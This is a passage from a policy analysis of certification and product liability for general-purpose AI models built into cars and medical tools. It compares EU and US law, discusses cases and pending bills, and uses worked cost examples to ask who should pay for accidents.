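The audits could still be useful to integrators if the minimum standards covered providers' dealings with them. An auditor could check whether a provider records faults that customers report, warns other customers about them, and gives notice before it changes or withdraws a model. The auditor could also compare the provider's usage policy with the uses its sales staff promote. NVIDIA would be a good test because it supplies driving models to carmakers, and an audit limited to its general management would miss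 much of what matters for road safety.

### Objections and how well the replies hold up

Certifying only finished products is expensive for small integrators and duplicates a lot of testing. Suppose 20 companies build medical products on the same model. Each spends 1,000 hours testing general abilities, such as reading tables, and 500 hours testing its own product. Together they spend 30,000 hours. If one laboratory tested the general abilities once and shared the results, the total would fall to 11,000 hours.

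Defenders of product certification have two valid arguments for repeating some of the tests, though not all of them. General results may not hold once an integrator adds its own instructions and data, and separate teams may find faults that a single laboratory would miss. Sharing results would help small integrators most, provided that the model provider does not pass on the cost through higher prices. If only the largest providers could afford a full model certificate, many products would depend on the same few models and share their faults.

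Private certifiers have a financial reason to be lenient, since the companies they assess usually choose and pay them. SB 813 proposed to address this by letting the attorney general withdraw a certifier's approval, but that is a weak safeguard if the state learns of poor work only after an accident. A more effective safeguard would be for a regulator to assign the auditors, publish their findings and repeat a sample of their tests. FDA's paper would similarly require the experts who judge a device's answers, or a language model used as the judge, to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer.

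Certificates can also become outdated. If an examination takes six months and a provider releases a new version every four months, the certificate will always cover an older version. Integrators would then have to choose between a certified model and a newer one that may have fewer faults. A certificate that carried over automatically to new versions would avoid this delay, but it would cover models that nobody had examined. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a short set of important tests for each version, and the full examination only if the results change noticeably. Someone would still have to check that the short set covers the abilities that products depend on.

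An audit of a company can also give false assurance about its products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified its quality system. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that, under the rules then in force, certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical-device makers. The equivalent for AI would be an auditor testing the live model without warning, as well as reading the provider's policies.

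The word "certified" can mislead operators too. A hospital may assume that a model's medical certificate covers every medical question. The certificate can list the version, tasks and patients it covers, but a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to read it. The product should therefore enforce the limits itself, for example by refusing to recommend a dose for a child if the tests included only adults.

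## Who is liable under existing law

If a certified product injures someone, courts decide under liability law who, if anyone, must compensate them. That law differs between US states and will change in the EU on 9 December 2026.

Suppose a carmaker licenses a general-purpose model and builds it into a driver-assistance system. In 2027, one of its cars is travelling at 50 km/h, with the driver looking at his phone, when a woman pushing a shopping trolley is crossing the road 20 metres ahead. If the system started braking hard within 0.3 seconds, the car would stop almost 4 metres short of her. The system takes one second, and the car hits her at about 35 km/h.

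### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, she could claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older cars mostly stay under the old rules, but the law treats a substantially modified product as new, so a software update that gives a 2024 car a new driving model could bring it under the new directive.

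The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states had finished their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), so at least four countries now have one. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

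If the accident happens in a country that missed the deadline, the pedestrian normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The court would have to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a separate claim against the state for its delay.

### Whether the model is a product

The old directive did not make clear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Its preamble names providers of AI systems as manufacturers but does not mention providers of general-purpose models.

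The directive excludes information, such as e-books and source code, but a model provider would have a weak case that a file of weights is only information, because the car runs the weights to decide when to brake. The directive also defines a component broadly, as any tangible or intangible item built into a product or connected with it. This includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, so a hosted model would qualify even if a court hesitated to call it software.

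The definition probably does not cover a large teacher model that engineers used only to train the small model in the car. The teacher is neither in the car nor connected to it, so the pedestrian probably could not sue its provider as a component maker, even if the small model's mistake came from the teacher.

Free and open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a carmaker builds such software into a car, the carmaker, not the developer, is liable for the software's faults. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, as does collecting personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the supply is commercial when a company gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

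### What the pedestrian has to prove

The pedestrian must prove that she was injured, that the car was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court must consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. A carmaker would therefore struggle to argue that its system was safe as long as the driver never looked away. If the system's only purpose is to prevent collisions, its failure to do so also counts towards a finding that it is defective.

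Once her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the preamble, this includes documents that the defendant has to compile, such as a table of all late stops in its test records. The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so if only the model provider knows that its model recognises trolleys late, she has a good reason to sue it together with the carmaker.

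National rules on evidence disclosure may differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for companies that refuse.

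The court must presume a defect in three situations, although the defendant can rebut the presumption:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctions in normal or foreseeable use

A car that accelerates towards a pedestrian obviously malfunctions, but braking 0.7 seconds too late is probably not an obvious malfunction, because a witness could not tell whether anything was wrong. The presumption about safety rules also helps less with cars than with some other products. From August 2028, a patient may be able to cite a medical device's breach of the AI Act's technical requirements. Those requirements do not apply directly to vehicles, so the pedestrian would need to find a breach of vehicle law.

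She is more likely to rely on another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that she need not explain how the AI works. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

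### Who pays the pedestrian and who pays in the end

Suppose the court sets her damages at €600,000. The carmaker is liable for the whole car, including the model. If a defect in the model made the car defective, the model provider is liable too. She can then collect the full €600,000 from either company, which lawyers call joint and several liability. If the provider is outside the EU, she can also claim from the model's importer or the provider's authorised representative.

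The driver's inattention does not reduce what the companies owe her. If the driver himself were injured, his carelessness could reduce or defeat his claim.

The model provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect comes from the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. This defence would probably succeed if, for example, the provider's documents specified a computer on which the model responds in 0.2 seconds, but the carmaker installed a cheaper one on which it takes 0.9 seconds. It would probably fail if the model was slow to recognise trolleys on any computer. Often both companies will have contributed to the defect, perhaps because the model has trouble with cluttered scenes and the carmaker's wide-angle cameras produce many of them. Since the provider has to prove its defence, uncertainty about the cause favours the pedestrian.

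A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. It cannot do so for software within its control, including components that another company supplies with the manufacturer's consent. A carmaker that relies on a hosted model would therefore probably be liable for an unannounced update that makes the model slower.

Both companies could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Much depends on how the court describes the defect. Engineers know that models overlook unusual objects, but perhaps nobody knew that this one overlooked trolleys at dusk. If an ordinary simulation with a trolley would have revealed the problem, the defence should fail even if the company never ran one. Freeman and colleagues list Germany and eight other countries that keep this defence, while Finland's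 draft omits it.

In practice, the car's compulsory insurance would often pay the pedestrian first, and the insurer could then take over her claim against the companies. A carmaker that has paid can seek a contribution from the model provider under national law and their contract. If the provider's fair share were €360,000 but the licence validly capped its liability to the carmaker at €50,000, the carmaker would bear the remaining €550,000.

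Under the directive, an integrator that has agreed not to seek a contribution from a small software company that supplies it cannot seek one later. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already provides for such agreements. Large model providers do not qualify for the rule, but may be able to negotiate similar protection.

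### Operators and the withdrawn AI liability directive

The Product Liability Directive mainly covers companies that make or supply products, so it is of little use to someone suing a careless driver or hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

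A patient who thinks a hospital relied carelessly on a treatment tool therefore has to prove the carelessness under national law. Suing the tool's maker may be easier. An operator can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the maker's consent and then puts it into service. This might happen if a hospital turned an AI office assistant into a treatment tool.

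Operators cannot use the directive to recover their own business losses. If an AI controller at a waterworks ruins a pump and injures an employee, the employee can claim for the injury, but the waterworks cannot claim for the pump.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

If the accident happened in the United States, state law would mostly decide who is liable. The pedestrian could sue for negligence, product liability or both.

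Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A well-known formula by the judge Learned Hand treats a company as negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second braking sensor costs $15 per car and would prevent one serious injury for every 50,000 cars, with an average loss of $1.5 million. Then P × L is $30, so leaving out the sensor would be negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they weigh the same considerations.

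The model provider could argue that it did not foresee this accident. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its output. This argument goes too far if it means that nobody is negligent, because a company usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, and anyone who supplies a model for driving can foresee that it will sometimes overlook a person. A provider that did not know its model was being used for driving has a better argument.

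American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. An item has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack. This rarely describes a model, since every car has the same copy. The pedestrian would more likely claim a design defect. Some states judge a design by what consumers expect, while others compare its risks and benefits and usually require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

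A car is clearly a product, but model providers can still dispute whether a model supplied on its own is one. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), American courts increasingly consider how software works and how it is designed, and have extended this approach from social media to AI chatbots.

### The component-parts doctrine

American law is generally more lenient than EU law towards suppliers of general-purpose parts. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, says a component supplier is liable in two situations. In the first, the component is itself defective and causes the harm. In the second, the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

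The idea is that a company that sells a sound valve should not have to study every machine that might contain it. This seems to fit general-purpose models well, but it is harder to say what makes a model sound. A model that occasionally misreads an image may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs and far too unreliable for braking, so the provider can say that the carmaker chose the wrong part. But a model that drops the last image in every sequence because of a programming error would be defective in almost any use.

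Giving ordinary technical advice or building a part to the buyer's specifications does not usually count as substantial participation. A provider would probably be protected if it offers the same hosted model to every customer, but probably not if it tunes the model to a carmaker's cameras and helps decide when the car should brake.

A provider may know best how to use its model safely, but the more it helps with the integration, the more liability it risks. In the EU, a component maker is liable for a defective component even if it takes no part in the integration.

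The pedestrian's chances against each company depend on why the car stopped late:

| Cause of the late stop | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds late in any product because of a fault | Carmaker and model provider | Carmaker, and the provider if the model itself counts as defective |
| The carmaker chose a computer that is too slow | Carmaker; the provider has a defence | Carmaker, and the provider only if it took a substantial part in that choice |
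| The provider's update slowed a hosted model | Probably both | Carmaker, and perhaps the provider for negligence |
| The system lets an inattentive driver rely on it too much | Carmaker; the driver under national traffic law | Often driver and carmaker, according to their shares of fault |

### Google as an alleged component supplier

The closest American decision on a model supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the app's characters. The decision sets out Google's alleged connection to the app. The app's founders had worked on language models at Google and, according to Garcia, the model behind the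 app was first built there. Google also began supplying the cloud computing that ran the model in May 2023.

Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, but on 21 May 2025 the court let the claim against Google as a component-part manufacturer go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* says the judge relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property to the app's design and provided essential infrastructure. On those allegations, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, lists the further allegation that integrating the model made the app defective and caused the death.

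Google told Law360, for its article *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it strongly disagreed and had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true and decide only whether they would support a claim, so it did not decide who was right.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good reason, reopen the case. The earlier order therefore shows that a model supplier can face a product liability claim, but it is weak authority for holding ordinary suppliers liable. Unlike most suppliers, Google once employed Character.AI's founders and allegedly built the first version of its model.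 Lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT do not test whether a supplier is liable for another company's product, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product.

### Tesla and the inattentive driver

*Benavides v. Tesla* is closer to the pedestrian's accident, although Tesla had developed its own software. In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car while the driver was looking for his dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

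Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, particularly because he had his foot on the accelerator. The claimants replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

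The verdict shows that a driver's serious mistake does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. But Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. If a Florida jury awarded the pedestrian $600,000 and divided the fault in the same way, she would have to collect $402,000 from the driver, who might have little insurance. Under the EU directive, she could demand the whole amount from the carmaker. If the carmaker had licensed its AI model from another company, the Florida jury might also have to divide the remaining 33 per cent between the carmaker and the model provider.

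### When a model that is usually right is defective

In a design-defect claim, the court has to judge a model that works in most situations but fails in a few. Suppose an update reduces dangerous late stops from 40 to 25 per billion kilometres, but eight of the 25 involve trolleys that the old version recognised. A pedestrian injured in one of those eight cases could argue that the old version would have saved her. In the United States this would probably not be enough, because an alternative design is not reasonable if it would cause equal or greater harm elsewhere. She would have a stronger argument that the carmaker should have kept the new version and added an independent, conventional braking system that responds to any solid obstacle. If competitors already use such a system, that could be strong evidence that the alternative was reasonable.

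The EU directive does not require the claimant to identify another design. The public can reasonably expect a car not to run over someone with a trolley in clear view, even if the car has fewer accidents than human drivers overall. People probably cannot expect it to stop for someone who jumps out two metres ahead. For cases in between, courts will need evidence of how the whole product performs in similar situations. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, which makes it harder for companies to blame the nature of AI.

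A court's finding that one car is defective could affect many others, because the preamble lets courts treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All cars with the same model, computer and cameras might qualify, though the carmaker could argue that the defect appears only with trolleys. A later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so companies can fix faults without automatically losing the next case.

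### What disclaimers do

A model provider's terms may exclude liability or ban the model's use in vehicles, but an injured pedestrian never agreed to them. Under the EU directive, a contract cannot limit a company's liability to an injured person, and national law cannot cap it. American law also disregards most disclaimers when a defective new product injures somebody. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by warning about everything that might go wrong.

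A usage policy can still help the model provider indirectly. If the carmaker ignored a clear ban on driving uses, the provider can argue that its model was not defective for any use it had offered. That argument would be much weaker if the provider's engineers had helped the carmaker install the model. In some American states, a supplier can also meet its duty to warn by informing a knowledgeable buyer and reasonably relying on that buyer to pass the warning on. A specific warning that the model recognises trolleys late would be more useful for meeting this duty than a general ban on safety-critical uses.

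Between businesses, disclaimers have much more effect. A contract can cap what the carmaker recovers from the model provider, or require the carmaker to reimburse the provider for claims by injured people. The provider might then pay the pedestrian €600,000 and recover all of it from the carmaker. If the integrator is a small company that goes bankrupt after the accident, this promise is worth little, and the provider bears the loss unless somebody has insured it.

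## Proposals to change who pays

A company that expects to be liable for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists and lawyers therefore often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". With a general-purpose model, both the provider and the integrator may fit this description, because each can take precautions that the other cannot.

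### What prevention costs each party

Suppose a treatment tool has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs €50 million, perhaps a dosing fault that harms dozens of patients before anyone notices. The expected cost is €500,000 a year. The integrator can add an independent guard for €100,000 a year, which cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected cost by €400,000. The model provider can run more thorough tests for €300,000 a year, which cut the chance to 0.6 per cent. For a single product without a guard, the tests reduce the expected cost by €200,000, which is less than the price of the tests.

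If the product has both and their effects multiply, the remaining chance is

1% × 1/5 × 3/5 = 0.12%,

and the expected cost is €60,000. The tests then save only €40,000 for a product that already has a guard. But the provider can run them once for all its customers. If 20 companies sell guarded products built on the same model, the tests save €800,000 in total, and they pay for themselves from the eighth product onwards.

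| Precautions for 20 products | Cost of precautions | Expected cost of accidents | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €10m | €10m |
| Provider's tests only | €0.3m | €6m | €6.3m |
| Guards only | €2m | €2m | €4m |
| Guards and tests | €2.3m | €1.2m | €3.5m |

The effects may not multiply in practice. If the tests find only faults that the guard would have stopped anyway, they save nothing for guarded products. If they find exactly the faults that the guard misses, they could save much more than €40,000 each.

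If the law made integrators pay for every accident, each would buy a guard, but none would pay €300,000 for tests that would save it €40,000. All 20 could split the bill at €15,000 each, though each would prefer the others to pay. The provider could also run the tests and raise its price by €20,000, if its customers could tell that the tests were good. If the law made only the provider pay for accidents, the provider would run the tests, but the integrators would have no financial reason to install guards unless their contracts required it.

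Splitting the cost between the provider and the integrator can give both enough reason to act. The provider will run the tests if its share of the €800,000 exceeds the €300,000 they cost, so it must bear at least 37.5 per cent. Once the model has passed the tests, a guard saves €240,000 per product and costs €100,000, so the integrator must bear at least about 42 per cent to have reason to add one. Any split that leaves the provider with between 38 and 58 per cent works in this example. No legislator could calculate such a range for real products, but the example shows why putting the whole cost on one party can be a mistake.

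A negligence rule could also lead both to act, but only if courts counted all 20 products. A court that looked only at the injured patient's product would compare €300,000 with €40,000 and conclude that the provider was right to skip the tests.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill encourages safe development by holding companies "accountable for their choices", without prescribing particular steps. In August 2026, PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, still listed it as introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is passed first.

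A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also be strictly liable, even if it had not been careless, for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. "Design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected abilities the system develops, so a model provider could not argue that it never designed the behaviour that hurt someone. Claimants who challenge the design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

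Under one proposal, a deployer would be liable in the same way as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer, as long as the developer was part of the lawsuit and able to pay.

The bill describes only developers and deployers, but a treatment tool involves a model developer, a device company and a hospital. The hospital is clearly a deployer. The more natural reading is that the device company is both a deployer of the model, because it uses the model to serve others, and the developer of the tool, because the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or produces an AI system. If a court instead saw the company only as a deployer that used the model as intended, the company would be dismissed from the case and would have little reason to buy the guard. The total cost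 in the example would then be €6.3 million a year instead of €3.5 million. The bill's sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

Usage policies would matter more under this bill. An integrator that built a medical tool on a model whose terms forbid medical use might be liable for intentional misuse. The provider could still be liable too, because the court would consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether the model was defective. If the provider did not state an intended use, the court would infer one from how and to whom the provider sold the model.

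The bill would also stop a developer from unreasonably limiting its liability by contract. A licence that caps a large provider's liability at €50,000 might therefore be unenforceable, in which case the provider would still have a reason to run the tests.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. This helps patients, but it could make a hospital pay for a fault it could not have seen. The hospital could then claim the money back from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. Suppose having doctors recheck every recommendation would cost the hospital €600,000 a year and cut the risk by a tenth. With the guard and the tests in place, this would save €6,000. Making the hospital pay would therefore not lead it to take a worthwhile precaution itself, although it might ask for proof of insurance before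 buying the tool.

The National Law Review points out that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm occurred earlier. Covering earlier harm raises questions of fairness and cannot prevent accidents that have already happened. States could still offer stronger protection, according to Legiplex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2937*. State Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a similar bill in Illinois in February, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

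### Protection for developers who disclose

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced it in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, the developer must:

- publish a "model card" that describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations
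- publish the product's basic instructions, including hidden prompts, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes

The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers an important new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses the protection. The protection never covers recklessness or wilful misconduct. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* showed the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, half a year after it was supposed to take effect.

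Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that professionals can make informed choices if they know enough about AI tools. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), she denies that her bill gives AI "blanket immunity" and says professionals are ultimately responsible for their advice. The bill's best feature is its disclosure duties, which would make public much of what integrators now struggle to get from model providers. Integrators would also have to publish their own instructions to the model.

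But documents do not let a doctor catch every error, as Chanda and colleagues' experiment with citations showed. If a doctor checks a recommendation with reasonable care and still misses an error, the doctor is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient may receive nothing.

The definition of a developer covers both the company that trains a model and the company that sells it under its own brand. In the example, neither would avoid any damages by paying for the guard or the tests. The protection could even discourage testing, because it requires developers to disclose the failures they know about, and to publish new ones within 30 days of finding them, but does not require them to look for more.

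The bill would not help carmakers, since drivers are not licensed professionals as the bill uses the term. It probably would not cover services like those in Utah's later prescribing phases either, where the AI acts before any doctor has exercised judgement.

### What clinicians want from the FDA

Doctors' organisations object to doctors being the last party left to sue. The AMA, the main association of American physicians, wants liability to be "appropriately apportioned" and supports limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA for standards that vendors and developers would have to meet when they evaluate AI devices already in use (AHA, 2025). Vaidya reported that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible. These groups were responding to a consultation in which, according to Digital Health Insights, the FDA asked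 what responsibility hospitals have after they start using an AI tool, and what responsibility vendors have if they do not own the underlying model.

The industry's reply concentrates on regulation and hardly mentions damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects treatment. It is reasonable to treat such review as relevant to risk, but the proposal worries clinicians. If a doctor's review lets a company bring a device to market with less evidence, the doctor will be checking a less well-understood product and may be sued for missing an error.

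The FDA can give clinicians only part of what they want. It can require a developer to test a device and monitor it after sale, but courts, applying state law, decide who compensates a patient. Better evidence from the developer would still help doctors in court, since a doctor who relied on a well-tested device within its stated limits is less likely to seem careless.

The clinicians' argument is strongest for errors that nobody at the bedside could detect. It is weaker when a hospital uses a tool on patients the instructions exclude, or cuts the time doctors have to check its output, because the hospital can then prevent the harm more easily than anyone else.

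### Strict and shared liability for model providers

A court could divide damages using criteria such as control and the ability to prevent harm, which Reed and colleagues and Teichmann propose mainly for regulatory duties. These criteria can conflict. Teichmann considers it impractical to hold providers of open-weight models to some duties, because they give up control when they release the weights. That is true of duties to monitor how people use the model, but the provider had full control before the release and could have run the tests in the example then. Those tests would have been worth as much to 20 users of a downloaded model as to 20 users of a hosted one.

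Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed strict liability for harm from advanced AI, with punitive damages after some smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. His main concern is catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. In ordinary car crashes and dosing errors, strict liability would also mean that the injured person does not have to show which tests a reasonable provider would have run.

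The European Parliament proposed something similar in October 2020. Its text would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, including companies that continuously control the technology from the back end, such as the provider of a hosted model. All operators of a system would have been jointly liable and would have needed insurance. But the Parliament wanted to cap compensation for death and injury at €2 million per incident. If the €50 million accident counted as one incident, a guard would save its buyer only about €16,000 a year in strict liability, far less than the guard costs. The Commission instead made a fault-based proposal, which it has since withdrawn.

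### Insolvent integrators and insurance

A small company can have too little money for liability to influence it. Suppose the integrator in the example has assets of €5 million. It cannot lose more than that, even though the accident costs €50 million. The guard reduces the chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points, so for this company it is worth

0.8% × €5m = €40,000,

and it will not spend €100,000. An integrator needs at least €12.5 million at stake before the guard is worth buying. This problem arises under any rule that relies on the integrator to pay, however strict the rule is.

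Joint liability lets an injured patient collect full damages from the model provider, even if the company that built the product on its model cannot pay. The provider then has a reason to check its customers' finances and require safeguards, but it cannot do either for customers it does not know about.

Compulsory insurance works more directly. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, cover for the full €50 million would cost €500,000 a year without a guard and €100,000 with one, so the integrator would buy the guard to save €400,000 a year on its premium. Some small companies could not afford even the lower premium and would leave the market. That is the right outcome if their products do more harm than good, but patients could also lose tools whose medical benefits far exceed the price a hospital pays.

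In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California working group on AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) describe insurance as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement for it. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the law protects a developer from claims, as the RISE Act would, the insurer has no reason to ask about the developer's safeguards.

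Britain's law on self-driving cars shows how this could work. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This leaves the insurer, rather than an injured pedestrian, to find out which company trained the model. The insurer has more money and experience for the task, as well as data from other accidents.

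However, products that share a model are harder to insure, because their accidents may not be independent. With guards and tests in place, the 20 products have an expected cost of €1.2 million a year, but one bad update to the common model could cause accidents in all of them at once and cost €1 billion. An insurer would have to hold much more capital in case this happened, or limit how many products built on the same model it covers. It would also need to know which model each product contains, and not every integrator can provide this information.

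### When suppliers withdraw

A provider that has to pay for accidents can also stop serving the customers who might cause them. Suppose the provider in the example earns €1 million a year from the 20 device companies. If it had to pay for its tests and all accidents involving guarded products, it would spend €1.5 million. It could stay in the market by charging each customer another €25,000. If it could not make sure customers had guards, it would need another €265,000 from each, and would probably ban medical use instead.

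This has happened with a different general-purpose product. In the 1980s, the American company Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many implants broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of its material. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants.

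Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers of materials and components for implants and lets them leave a lawsuit at an early stage. The protection has conditions:

- The supplier must not itself be the manufacturer or seller of the implant.
- The material must have met the specifications in the contract. If it did not, and this caused the harm, the supplier is liable.
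- After a judgment against the manufacturer, a court can bring the supplier back if the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm. The manufacturer's share must then deserve a reduction, or the patient must be unlikely to recover the full damages from the others.

Silicone gel breast implants, which were the subject of mass lawsuits at the time, are excluded. The manufacturer of the implant remains liable throughout.

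The law's definition of a component includes parts that have important uses outside implants and no medical purpose of their own. This also fairly describes a general-purpose model. Model providers could argue, as DuPont did, that the legal costs of serving a small market might drive them out of it, even if they would win in court.

The comparison with Teflon is weakest on specifications. A laboratory can check whether a batch of Teflon has the agreed purity, but a contract cannot define the right answer to every medical question. If the contract specified only that the model respond within two seconds and in the correct format, the provider would be protected almost regardless of what the model recommended. A hosted model can also change after delivery, unlike Teflon. And in a treatment tool that consists of little more than a language model, the model does much more than an inert material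 does in an implant.

A version for AI could protect a provider only if the provider supplied a fixed model whose measured error rates on agreed medical tasks matched those in the contract, and disclosed any known faults. Such a version would also need the clause that restores liability for negligent suppliers, because otherwise a patient harmed by a bankrupt integrator's product would have nobody to claim from.

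### Safe harbours for approved products

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some claims if it meets a set standard. American medical device law already has a strong one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device with full FDA approval, because such claims would add to federal requirements. Devices with 510(k) clearance, the usual route for AI, mostly lack this protection.

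Representative Brian Mast's May 2026 amendment (House Transportation Committee, 2026) would do something similar for cars. A manufacturer that complies with a federal vehicle safety standard can now still be liable to an injured person. The amendment would protect it from claims that it should have exceeded the standard. If a braking standard tested cars only with a dummy of a walking adult, a carmaker that passed might not have to compensate a woman hit while pushing a shopping trolley, even if a cheap software change would have made the car stop for her.

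In the example, if protection depended on having the guard and the tests, all the companies would pay for them, and no court would have to work out who could have prevented what. But the protection would also remove the incentive to do more. If someone invented a check that cost €10,000 a year and halved the remaining €60,000 risk, a company that already had immunity would gain nothing by adding it until the regulator updated the standard, and standards for AI have been slow to arrive. A safe harbour that covers only punitive damages, or that lets claimants overcome it by showing the company knew of a specific fault, would preserve more of the incentive.

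An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would base protection partly on the size of the disaster. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card". A single car crash would be far below the threshold, but a faulty model update that injured patients through all 20 products might be above it. The provider is best placed to prevent this second kind of accident.

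### Federal override of state law

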